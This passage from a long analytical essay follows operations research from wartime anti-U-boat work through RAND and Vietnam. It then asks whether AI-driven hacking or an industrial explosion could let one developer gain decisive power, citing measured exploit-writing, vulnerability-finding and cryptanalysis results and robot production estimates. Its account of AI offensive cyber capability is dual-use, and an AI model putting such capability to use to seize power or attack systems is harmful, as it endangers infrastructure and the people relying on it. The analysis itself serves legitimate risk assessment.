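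By 1941 the analysts were working much closer to the people who could use their results. Blackett explained in a note that year, which the Air Ministry reprints, that this was because the useful data were in the operations rooms, in signals, charts and combat reports, and secrecy kept them from the technical laboratories. He thought just collecting the data was enormously important, because staff officers often did not know what their own forces were achieving.

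The head of a research section could also go straight to the commander-in-chief. The scientists only gave advice, which made it easier for officers to accept them. Working in the headquarters building helped too. When Fighter Command moved its section a short distance away in 1943, the work soon got worse.

This work took very few people. Coastal Command's section never had more than about 25, and in March 1945 the RAF had about 200 scientific officers doing operational research around the world. Every attack on a U-boat produced a report, so the section could quickly see the results of its recommendations and revise them.

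The advice worked best when it was easy to follow. Williams's colleagues found that U-boat crews usually saw the aircraft first, because the planes' dark undersides stood out against the sky. They encouraged experiments with lighter paint, and by the end of 1941 Coastal Command had painted the undersides of its anti-submarine aircraft white.

Bomber Command's scientists had much less success with fuel tanks. They argued that German shells were igniting the vapour in half-empty tanks, and that filling the space with nitrogen would prevent this. Government researchers fired one incendiary round into each of two tanks, and both exploded. Trials and discussions continued regardless. Bomber Command demanded the system in April 1943. The first aircraft to carry it flew a year later but had to be withdrawn because of defects, and the system had made little difference by the end of the war. Physics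 Today's *Blackett* reports that Blackett thought operational research often did more for weapons than new research and development did. The fuel tank case suggests that this was true mainly when acting on the research didn't require building complicated equipment.

### How the Germans responded

U-boats based in France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, and Coastal Command's aircraft hunted them there. Its scientists used a simple formula to check how well the hunt was going:

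expected sightings = surfaced U-boats per square mile × square miles searched

The area searched was the hours flown multiplied by the aircraft's speed and by the width of the strip in which a crew could expect to notice a U-boat. If crews saw fewer U-boats than expected, the Germans had probably found a way to avoid them.

The Germans repeatedly adapted to the aircraft hunting their U-boats. In the summer of 1942, radar and a new airborne searchlight made it dangerous for U-boats to surface at night. That autumn the U-boats began to carry a receiver that detected the radar, which made the hunt less effective that winter. Early in 1943 the British introduced a radar that the receiver couldn't detect. U-boats then surfaced by day and fought back with guns, and between May and the first week of August aircraft sank 28 of them and damaged 22.

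On 5 August the U-boats went back to crossing submerged during the day. That month 32 crossed without loss. In September and October another 130 crossed, and aircraft sank three. The Germans could change a procedure as easily as the British could, and this change ended the most successful phase of the campaign almost at once. But it didn't restore the U-boats' earlier position, because their attacks on convoys were also failing.

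Wolf packs had already reduced the value of convoys, because a U-boat that found a convoy called in others. The US Navy's analysts estimated that sailing in convoys of 30 should have cut losses to a tenth, mainly because U-boats would find so few convoys. In early 1942, ships in convoy in American waters suffered about a fifth of the losses of ships sailing alone. An average of one extra U-boat per contact would account for the difference. If each contact had brought in ten effective attackers, the advantage would have disappeared.

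Weapons and Warfare notes that John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, credited the scientists Blackett, Williams and several of their colleagues by name with much of the victory. He later wrote, however, that nobody could forecast the result of a battle "by doing sums". McCue replies that the sums about the Bay were more right than wrong.

### The dispute over bombing German homes

The analysts had much less influence over how Britain used its heavy bombers. Blackett and Williams wanted more of them to hunt U-boats, while the RAF's leaders wanted them to bomb Germany.

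In August 1941 a civil servant, D. M. Butt, used photographs to check where the RAF's bombs were falling. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Winston Churchill's personal scientific adviser, had ordered the inquiry because he doubted the RAF's results, according to Weapons and Warfare. The RAF couldn't hit factories at night, so in February 1942 the Air Ministry told it to concentrate on whole cities.

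On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill an estimate of what this could do. Using data from German raids on British towns, he calculated that one ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected each bomber to drop about 40 tons before the Germans shot it down, and British factories to produce 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half the bombs hit built-up areas, the total was easy to work out:

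10,000 × 40 × ½ × (100 to 200) = 20 to 40 million people

Germany's 58 largest towns had about 22 million inhabitants. Cherwell had little doubt that losing their homes would break the people's spirit.

Henry Tizard, a chemist and long-standing government adviser, and Blackett both thought that Cherwell expected too many bombers and too many hits. C. P. Snow, a novelist and wartime official, later wrote that Tizard had found the estimate five times too high and Blackett six times, and that the bombing survey after the war put it at ten times. Snow had been on Tizard's side, and his account makes the dispute sound simpler than it was. Tizard objected in a minute to Cherwell on 20 April 1942 that the bombing could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. Cherwell replied on 22 April that even Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany. Earlier that month, J. W. Baker of the Air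 Staff had compared Cherwell's estimate of the bombs needed with one by Air Marshal Tedder, found little difference, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough.

So Churchill could find experts to support either answer, and he had made his choice before most of them replied. The order to bomb cities came six weeks before Cherwell did his calculation. An army general, John Kennedy, complained that Churchill decided bombing policy almost entirely with Charles Portal, the head of the RAF. Weapons and Warfare describes widespread dissent in Whitehall that swayed neither man.

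Even a perfect estimate of the number of homeless people wouldn't have shown whether they would stop supporting the war, which was what mattered. The survey of Hull and Birmingham that supplied Cherwell's figures had found no panic in either town. German arms production went on rising until the summer of 1944.

### Where to keep the bombers

After the war, the US Air Force funded RAND, a research organisation in California, to study its longer-term problems. RAND (1996) attributes its early successes to access to the Air Force at every level and wide freedom to choose what to study, conditions much like Blackett's.

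RAND's most famous study began in 1951, when the Air Staff wanted advice on bases for its nuclear bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led it. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared bases by their distance from targets, good entry points into Soviet air defences, sources of supplies, and places from which the Soviet Union could attack them. A base near the Soviet Union made targets cheaper to reach, but Soviet aircraft could also reach the base, and a surprise attack could destroy most of the bombers on the ground. Wohlstetter's group recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

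In 1952 General Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, asked RAND to speed up the study. RAND finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed it widely within the Air Force, which largely followed the advice. As a result, the United States became harder to disarm, and therefore more powerful, without having to buy more bombers.

Nobody could check the result as Williams had, though, because the Soviet Union never attacked the bases. The advice also went out of date quickly. In a second paper from 1954, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman found that the protection planned or recommended for the bombers would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade.

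### McNamara's Pentagon

Robert McNamara left the presidency of Ford to become US Secretary of Defense in 1961, and brought several RAND analysts into the Pentagon. One of them, the economist Charles Hitch, introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had each drawn up their own budgets, mostly one year at a time. Hitch grouped spending by purpose, such as nuclear retaliation or transport, and projected the costs several years ahead. McNamara could then compare a Navy missile with an Air Force bomber meant for the same job.

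Another economist from RAND, Alain Enthoven, ran the office that made these comparisons. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described its methods in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The analysts usually asked what the next purchase would add. They estimated, for example, that 400 one-megaton warheads landing on the Soviet Union would destroy 76 per cent of its industry, and that doubling the number to 800 would raise this to only 77 per cent.

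Such calculations gave McNamara power over the generals and admirals, who could no longer get a weapon just by insisting that they needed it. He kept the B-70 bomber out of production, and in 1962 he cancelled Skybolt, an expensive air-launched missile that had failed its tests. But Britain had planned its nuclear force around Skybolt, and President Kennedy had to offer Britain Polaris submarine missiles to end the dispute. Comparing American weapons by cost and effect was little help in predicting the dispute.

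### Vietnam

The American strategy in Vietnam was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. That made the body count after a battle a measure of progress, and officers who wanted promotion had a reason to exaggerate it. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed generals who had commanded there, and 61 per cent said the body counts were often inflated. From 1967, American advisers also graded some 12,000 villages and hamlets every month.

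Even with accurate figures, the United States would still have had to answer two political questions: whether the South Vietnamese would fight for their government, and how many deaths the leaders in Hanoi would accept before giving up. Without an answer to the second, nobody could tell whether a given number of enemy dead was anywhere near enough.

Enthoven and Smith reply that critics blame the wrong people. Military commanders chose the strategy and produced the body counts, while the systems analysis office had no formal responsibility for either. They think Washington analysed the war too little.

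The Vietnam War provides good evidence that better analysis alone does not give power. In the spring of 1967 General Westmoreland, the American commander, wanted up to 200,000 more troops. Alain Enthoven, the Pentagon's head of systems analysis, told Defense Secretary McNamara that the enemy had started the shooting in more than 90 per cent of company-sized firefights. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by choosing when to fight, probably to about 2,000 a week, however many Americans arrived. If he was right, the American strategy of attrition could not work. President Johnson approved roughly a quarter of the troops and kept the strategy.

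This clears the analysts of much of the blame, but not McNamara, who had relied heavily on the same kinds of numbers early in the war. The episode is also poor evidence that better analysis makes a government more powerful, since this government had the analysis and continued anyway.

### When analysis becomes power

Analysis multiplies what a force can already do. An air attack on a visible U-boat was about 16 times as likely to sink it in 1944 as in 1941, but the RAF needed aircraft to make the attack. The improvement was so large because the old method was so bad. A force that already sinks 40 per cent of its targets can at most multiply its success rate by two and a half. Somebody with excellent advice but no forces has to find a commander who has forces and wants the same thing.

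The analyst also needs to measure something close to the real goal. Britain wanted to sink U-boats and get ships home, and could count both. When a government wants an enemy to surrender, it can count homes destroyed or soldiers killed, but the enemy decides how much those losses matter.

Finally, it helps if the enemy isn't doing similar analysis. The German armed forces had no equivalent of operations research, according to the Air Ministry, so British analysts had to work out for themselves how the U-boats might attack large convoys more effectively. They worried that a pack would stay outside the escorts and fire salvos of long-range torpedoes into the mass of ships. The escorts would then be much less of an obstacle, and a large, dense convoy would be easier to hit.

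Lloyd and colleagues tested this idea with a computer simulation calibrated on two real convoy battles. They conclude that it could have given the U-boats a temporary victory in 1942 and much of 1943, though the Allies would still have won in the end. They blame Germany's failure to try it partly on its lack of operations research, and partly on its admiral's command style and a Nazi culture that celebrated individual aces. Large convoys might have been a mistake against an enemy with analysts as good as Blackett.

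## Can cyber operations give power without factories?

Blackett's advice was useless without ships. A cyber operation (breaking into other people's computers to spy, steal or do damage) needs much less support because the research produces the weapon itself. A program that breaks into one computer will usually work on others that run the same software, and copying it costs almost nothing. The internet already connects the attacker to most of the targets. Hacking was therefore the only one of Aschenbrenner's three routes to an early victory that a developer could follow entirely from a data centre.

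### From a flaw to an effect

An attacker first looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its makers never intended. The attacker then writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and gets it onto the target's computers. The attacker must then go unnoticed, sometimes for months, while learning how the network works and reaching the machines needed for the attack. Finally, the attacker causes the intended effect, such as a blackout, which in a war has to happen at the right time.

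Intelligence speeds up the search for software flaws most. An AI can study a copy of a popular program on its own machines, test each idea by seeing whether the program crashes, and fail thousands of times without alerting anybody. The later stages of an attack depend more on the target. Getting in depends on which software the target runs and how carefully its staff guard their passwords, and staying hidden depends on who is watching the network. To cause a blackout, the attacker must know what each computer controls and guess what the engineers will do when it fails, usually without rehearsing on the real grid.

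### What Mythos Preview can do

Some of the most detailed measurements concern Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, by asking each model to turn flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

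The search was also cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash the machine remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

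*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, denies that the model finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but its evidence for a leap is mainly about exploits, which attackers need.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One simulation requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations AISI was using in spring 2026. But AISI acknowledges that nobody defends these networks and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The simulations therefore provide good evidence about breaking in and moving around,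 but hardly any about staying hidden.

### The race to repair

A patch that fixes a software vulnerability also shows attackers where the flaw was, and users are exposed until they install it. They used to have some time to do so before an attack. In 2017 the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft issued the patch that would have stopped it.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found that this delay is becoming much more dangerous. Starting from a Firefox patch, the AI model Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla released the corrected version to users 18 days after publishing that fix. The model produced eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight from 21 Windows patches, and the Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

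These exploits would not have been enough for an attack. The Firefox tests used one component instead of the whole browser, and the Windows exploits gave full control only to someone who could already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues add that a real attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised defenders with early access up to $100 million in free use of the model. After a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and the company wrote that the limit was now how quickly people could check and patch them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12 per cent. The true share may be higher, because some maintainers release patches without announcing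 them and some reports may be mistaken. Still, some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Companies that repair their own software can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. So checking and installing repairs is often the slow part, and AI can do some of that too. AI will probably help least with industrial control systems and medical devices, whose owners can seldom shut them down for an update.

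### Weaknesses in cryptography

A programmer can correct a mistake in code within days, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who relies on that method has to switch to another, which can take years.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website comes from the right source. An international team designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

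Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly managed the project. The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so the discovery gave Anthropic no power over anyone.

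*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. The model also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That discovery took the model a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to check it. A shortage of experts to check AI's mathematics should still slow attackers less than it slows scholars, because an attacker can simply try the attack.

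On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. On 2 December, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had called for organisations to move immediately to newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the agency joined two other government bodies the same day in denying that there was any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

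Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The newer standards rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies had expected to need several years to move their own systems to the newer standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They have not said which algorithms are affected, so outsiders cannot judge how much an attacker could do.

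If the weaknesses are practical to exploit, they would be most valuable to a spy who kept them secret, because targets would keep trusting the old encryption methods. Even after a warning, targets would stay exposed until they had switched to new methods. The spy could also read encrypted messages intercepted years ago, which no repair can now protect. But two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months. They warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, so a third developer could find the same weaknesses and tell nobody.

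### How long a lead in hacking lasts

Followers are catching up in hacking about as fast as in other skills. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The better one, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap at six to seven months, using a different measure and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

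AISI cautioned that its result didn't show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. By the end of October, some evidence suggested that they were getting close. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw it.

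For this reason, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is too late to keep these abilities in trustworthy hands. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In October, so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as when AI's cyber risks started to materialise.

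All this makes hacking more common, and it also makes it harder for one developer to have an ability nobody else has. A lead of six months over open models, or a few weeks over another top company, leaves little time to break into every important system.

The gap could be far larger after an intelligence explosion. Cotra thinks the leader's AI might then outclass both human institutions and every rival AI, so that only Claude, for example, could adequately defend against Claude. A government in that position would have to trust the company with its security or go without protection. Cotra's argument depends on the research multiplier getting much higher than it is now. If it does, the leader could find flaws that no defender's AI had noticed.

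### Stuxnet and the sceptics

The history of cyber operations gives some reasons to doubt that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", a possibility that defence officials consider in *AI 2027*.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that spread itself between machines, sabotaged the centrifuges enriching uranium at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but the plant's output of enriched uranium still rose in 2010. Outside researchers discovered the worm that summer and published how it worked, which helped Iran remove it.

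The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong countries over weak ones. Many people had thought Stuxnet showed the opposite, that hacking would let weak countries threaten strong ones. Lindsay pointed out that the attackers had needed detailed intelligence about the plant, knowledge of centrifuges and a great deal of preparation, which few governments could manage. They reportedly tested the worm on real centrifuges of the same design.

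Erik Gartzke, also a political scientist, argued more broadly the same year in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that disrupting a country's computers does not conquer it, because the damage is usually temporary. To benefit, the attacker has to exploit the disruption before the victim recovers, which normally requires an army. The 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, often invoked in warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", would have made little sense without an invasion to follow. Japan attacked the American fleet so that its own forces could seize territory while the fleet was out of action.

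Gartzke also explained why hacking is a poor way to make threats. A state can parade its missiles and still use them afterwards. But if it shows an enemy exactly how it could shut down a power grid, the enemy can fix the flaw. If it stays vague, the enemy may not believe the threat.

Russia's operations in Ukraine mostly fit this account. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers after months inside the electricity companies' networks. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. A more sophisticated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2017 the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine around the world, did about $10 billion of damage and hit Russian companies too.

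Russia's best-timed cyber operation came about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network, including some that Ukraine's armed forces relied on. This shows that attackers can sometimes time an operation to the hour. But Ukraine found other ways to communicate, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv. When Russia wanted to do lasting damage to Ukraine's power grid that autumn, it used missiles and drones.

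However, Ukraine was unusually well prepared. It had faced Russian hackers for eight years, and American companies and government specialists helped defend it. A less experienced country might have done worse.

### Would cheap expertise remove the limits?

Small numbers of skilled people carried out all these operations. An AI developer could assign thousands of agents to a similar operation, so some of the limits they faced may not apply.

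Gartzke's argument about threats is much weaker if exploits are cheap. When an exploit took experts months to write, an attacker who revealed it gave up something valuable. If exploits cost $2,000 each, the attacker can reveal one and keep hundreds. The victim would have to suspect every system it owned. It might disconnect the most important ones, or rewrite old software in a programming language that rules out many common flaws, but neither can be done quickly. A weakness in widely used cryptography would be an even better threat, since the victim could know all about it and still need months to switch to a different method.

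Speed also helps an attacker stay hidden. Suppose an attacker needs access to 20 separate networks to shut down an army's communications, and the defenders of each have a 5 per cent chance per month of noticing an intruder. If preparation takes six months, the chance that none of them notices is about 0.2 per cent (0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002). If it takes a week, the chance is about 79 per cent.

Those inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that a hurried intruder is no easier to notice than a patient one. Lennart Maschmeyer, another political scientist, doubts this, arguing in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers who gain speed, a stronger effect or more control over the result usually lose some of the other two. An AI might work both quickly and carefully, but AISI tested on undefended networks, so its results can't show whether one would.

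Defenders will also have AI, but their job is harder in one respect, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a system has 50 exploitable flaws and the defender's AI finds and fixes 90 per cent of them, five remain. But an attacker often has to use several flaws in sequence. In one test Mythos Preview combined four to break out of a web browser, and fixing any one of them would have blocked that sequence. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, since they can check new code before anyone uses it, but think attackers could have the advantage until then.

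Some limits on cyber operations have little to do with expertise. An AI cannot reach a computer over the internet if the computer is offline. Stuxnet got into Natanz on portable drives, which somebody had to carry inside. An attacker who wants to reach isolated military systems will still need spies, careless employees or a compromised supplier, and recruiting people takes time however capable the AI is.

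People can also do without computers for a while, as Ukraine's engineers did. But if an attack hit thousands of substations at once, there would be too few engineers to visit them all, and a blackout that used to last hours might last days or weeks. AI makes such large attacks more feasible. To exploit the confusion, though, an attacker would still generally need soldiers.

### What an attacker could gain

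Espionage probably offers the most power for the least risk. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that people who warn about cyber threats exaggerate catastrophic war and neglect spying, which is far more common. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027 at about zero. That estimate looks much less plausible after the progress of 2026, but the point about spying doesn't depend on it.

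Stolen information is valuable only to someone who can act on it. During the Battle of the Atlantic, British codebreakers read many of the U-boats' radio messages, and the navy used them to steer convoys out of danger. In February 1942 the German navy improved its cipher machine, and Britain couldn't read the messages again until December. A government with access to its enemies' communications could gain a similar advantage in every crisis, as long as the enemies didn't find out. A company has no navy, but it could steal a rival's best model or learn whether officials were planning to nationalise it.

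Cyber operations can steal money, which anyone can use. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and Lambert mentions a suspected theft of billions from another exchange, Binance, in October 2026. The Bybit money was a large sum for a poor country under sanctions, but it would pay for only about two weeks of Anthropic's computing. A developer with Anthropic's computing bill and no customers would have to steal that much about every two weeks, while exchanges and police looked for the thief.

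Sabotage delays its target, which helps some attackers more than others. Losing a few months did little to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but an attacker with a two-month lead in AI research would double it by delaying its nearest rival for two months.

Coercion works well when the demand is small. In 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States. The company paid them about $4.4 million, far less than a long shutdown would have cost. A government asked to give up territory or disarm has much more to lose by agreeing, so a blackout that its engineers can eventually end is unlikely to persuade it. Ukraine kept fighting after Russia bombed its power stations for several winters.

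Even if a company's exploits need no factories, its AI needs enormous data centres at known addresses. A government under attack could send soldiers there or cut off their electricity.

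## How fast could new weapons be built and tested?

A software exploit can be used as soon as it works, but after an AI designs a new missile, somebody still has to build and test a prototype, set up a production line, find the materials and make enough missiles to affect a conflict. Anyone who expects a quick victory with new weapons has to explain how all this could happen before the leader's rivals catch up.

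### From idea to stockpile

In May 1940 Britain ordered a new fighter from the American company North American Aviation, which had the first airframe ready in 102 days but then had to wait for the engine. The RAF began flying the aircraft, the P-51 Mustang, on operations in 1942 and found that it performed poorly at high altitude. A different engine, the Merlin, solved the problem. A Mustang with a Merlin first flew in October 1942. American pilots took this version, which could protect bombers deep inside Germany, into combat in December 1943, three years and three months after the first airframe was ready.

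The Mustang is an example in *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon* (Lavelle, 2025), an essay by a US Navy engineering officer for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Lavelle argues that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every stage of weapons development. If AGI makes thought cheap, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and networks that bring back data from the battlefield. Every stage needs both kinds of input:

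| Stage | Thought | Physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing the shape, parts and software | Measuring how new materials behave |
| Prototype | Planning how to make each part | Making and assembling the parts |
| Test | Choosing tests and interpreting results | Flights, firings, wear, waiting for the right weather |
| Tooling | Laying out the production line | Making, installing and calibrating machines |
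| Materials | Finding suppliers and substitutes | Mining, refining, expanding suppliers' plants |
| Mass production | Scheduling and tracing faults | Machine hours and transport |

Suppose that AI makes all the thinking instantaneous and everything else takes as long as before. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ physical share of the original time

If physical work takes up half the development time, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. The tenfold speed-up in *Situational Awareness* would require physical work to take up no more than a tenth of the time. The 80-fold speed-up that would make a three-month lead worth 20 years would require it to take up no more than 1.25 per cent.

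AI could also shorten the physical work, for example by running many tests at once or skipping those that would yield little information. But parallel tests need more prototypes and more ranges. Lavelle predicts that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to "mere weeks". Lavelle's argument implies that this would be possible only for a country that had already built the ranges and factories, which is why Lavelle wants the United States to start building them now.

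### How far simulation can replace testing

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that no amount of intelligence will be enough to simulate how real objects behave, so designers will always need trial and error.

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon by exploding it in 1992, and has since used supercomputers and smaller experiments to judge whether its ageing warheads would still work. Its scientists can check their simulations against data from the more than 1,000 nuclear tests it had carried out by then. They would have much less data for a weapon unlike anything anyone had measured.

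Even a physical test can mislead if it differs from real use. Before the Second World War, the US Navy tested its Mark 14 torpedo with practice warheads that were lighter than the real ones. In combat the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep and often passed under its target. The navy confirmed this in mid-1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net, and took more than another year to deal with two faults in the detonator. A simulation that assumed the same wrong weight would have produced the same error as the original tests.

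Armed forces also test weapons to find out how often they fail. An army relying only on test firings needs 29 successes in a row to be 95 per cent sure that a missile works at least 90 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), and 299 to be equally sure that it works at least 99 per cent of the time. A maker of cheap drones could fly 299 in a day or two. A missile interceptor may cost millions of dollars and needs another missile to shoot at, so even 29 firings could take years. Simulations and tests of individual parts can reduce the number of firings needed, if the army trusts them.

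### The case for an industrial explosion

The most ambitious answer to the problem of mass production is an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows rapidly once robots and AI can build more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, divides the explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching them through phones or other sensors and advising them in real time. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be about twice as productive, firms would be about three times as well run, and the number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, extremely small machines (nanotechnology) build almost anything.

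Forethought expects the number of robots to double about once a year at the start of the second stage. One of its two methods starts with American manufacturers, which add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all of that added value went into new factories, this capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time to a year or less. The growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, because robots would get cheaper to make. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Forethought thinks robots might eventually double that fast.

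Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar starting speed with a different method. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and most of the output went into making more machines. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so the result does not depend on superintelligence.

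That is the speed of an already automated economy, and today's economy has very few suitable robots. Growth is slower in Binder's model of the transition. Total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. An EA Forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that this work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

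Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and go more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but making millions of robots will take years, even after someone designs a perfect one.

### A million robots a month

In AI 2027, the robot economy would take about a year to double if it had to supply itself, but it doubles faster because it can buy from the ordinary economy. AI directs the human builders through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Forethought's first stage, and most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

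In 2025 the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. A million a month is 12 million a year. From a round figure of 20,000 a year, the rise is:

12,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 600 ≈ 2^9.2

That is about nine doublings, which would take nine years at one doubling a year. To finish in one year, manufacturers would have to double their output about every six weeks.

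Growth could speed up. In the middle of Forethought's range, the growth rate would double after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the last three nine months, for a total of five and a quarter years. At the fast end, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and all nine would take about two years.

The starting point is also rising quickly. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, as many as in the whole of 2025. That is about 64,000 a year, so reaching 12 million would take a 188-fold rise, or about seven and a half doublings. The counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100, 22,000 and more than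 30,000, the last for Chinese companies alone. But the highest is less than double the lowest, so the difference matters little here.

Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled about every six months. At that pace, it would reach about 800,000 a year by the middle of 2028. To match the roughly 12 million a year that the zones in AI 2027 reach by the end of 2028, production would then have to double nearly four more times in six months, with each doubling taking less than seven weeks. Denain and Rivière doubt that even the present pace will last, because it began from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030, which is a tenth of AI 2027's rate and two years later.

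AI 2027 doesn't say its robots are humanoid. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so AI 2027's million robots a month is remarkable only if they can do skilled work. AI 2027 also has the zones convert existing factories, which could add a lot of capacity at once.

### Converting factories

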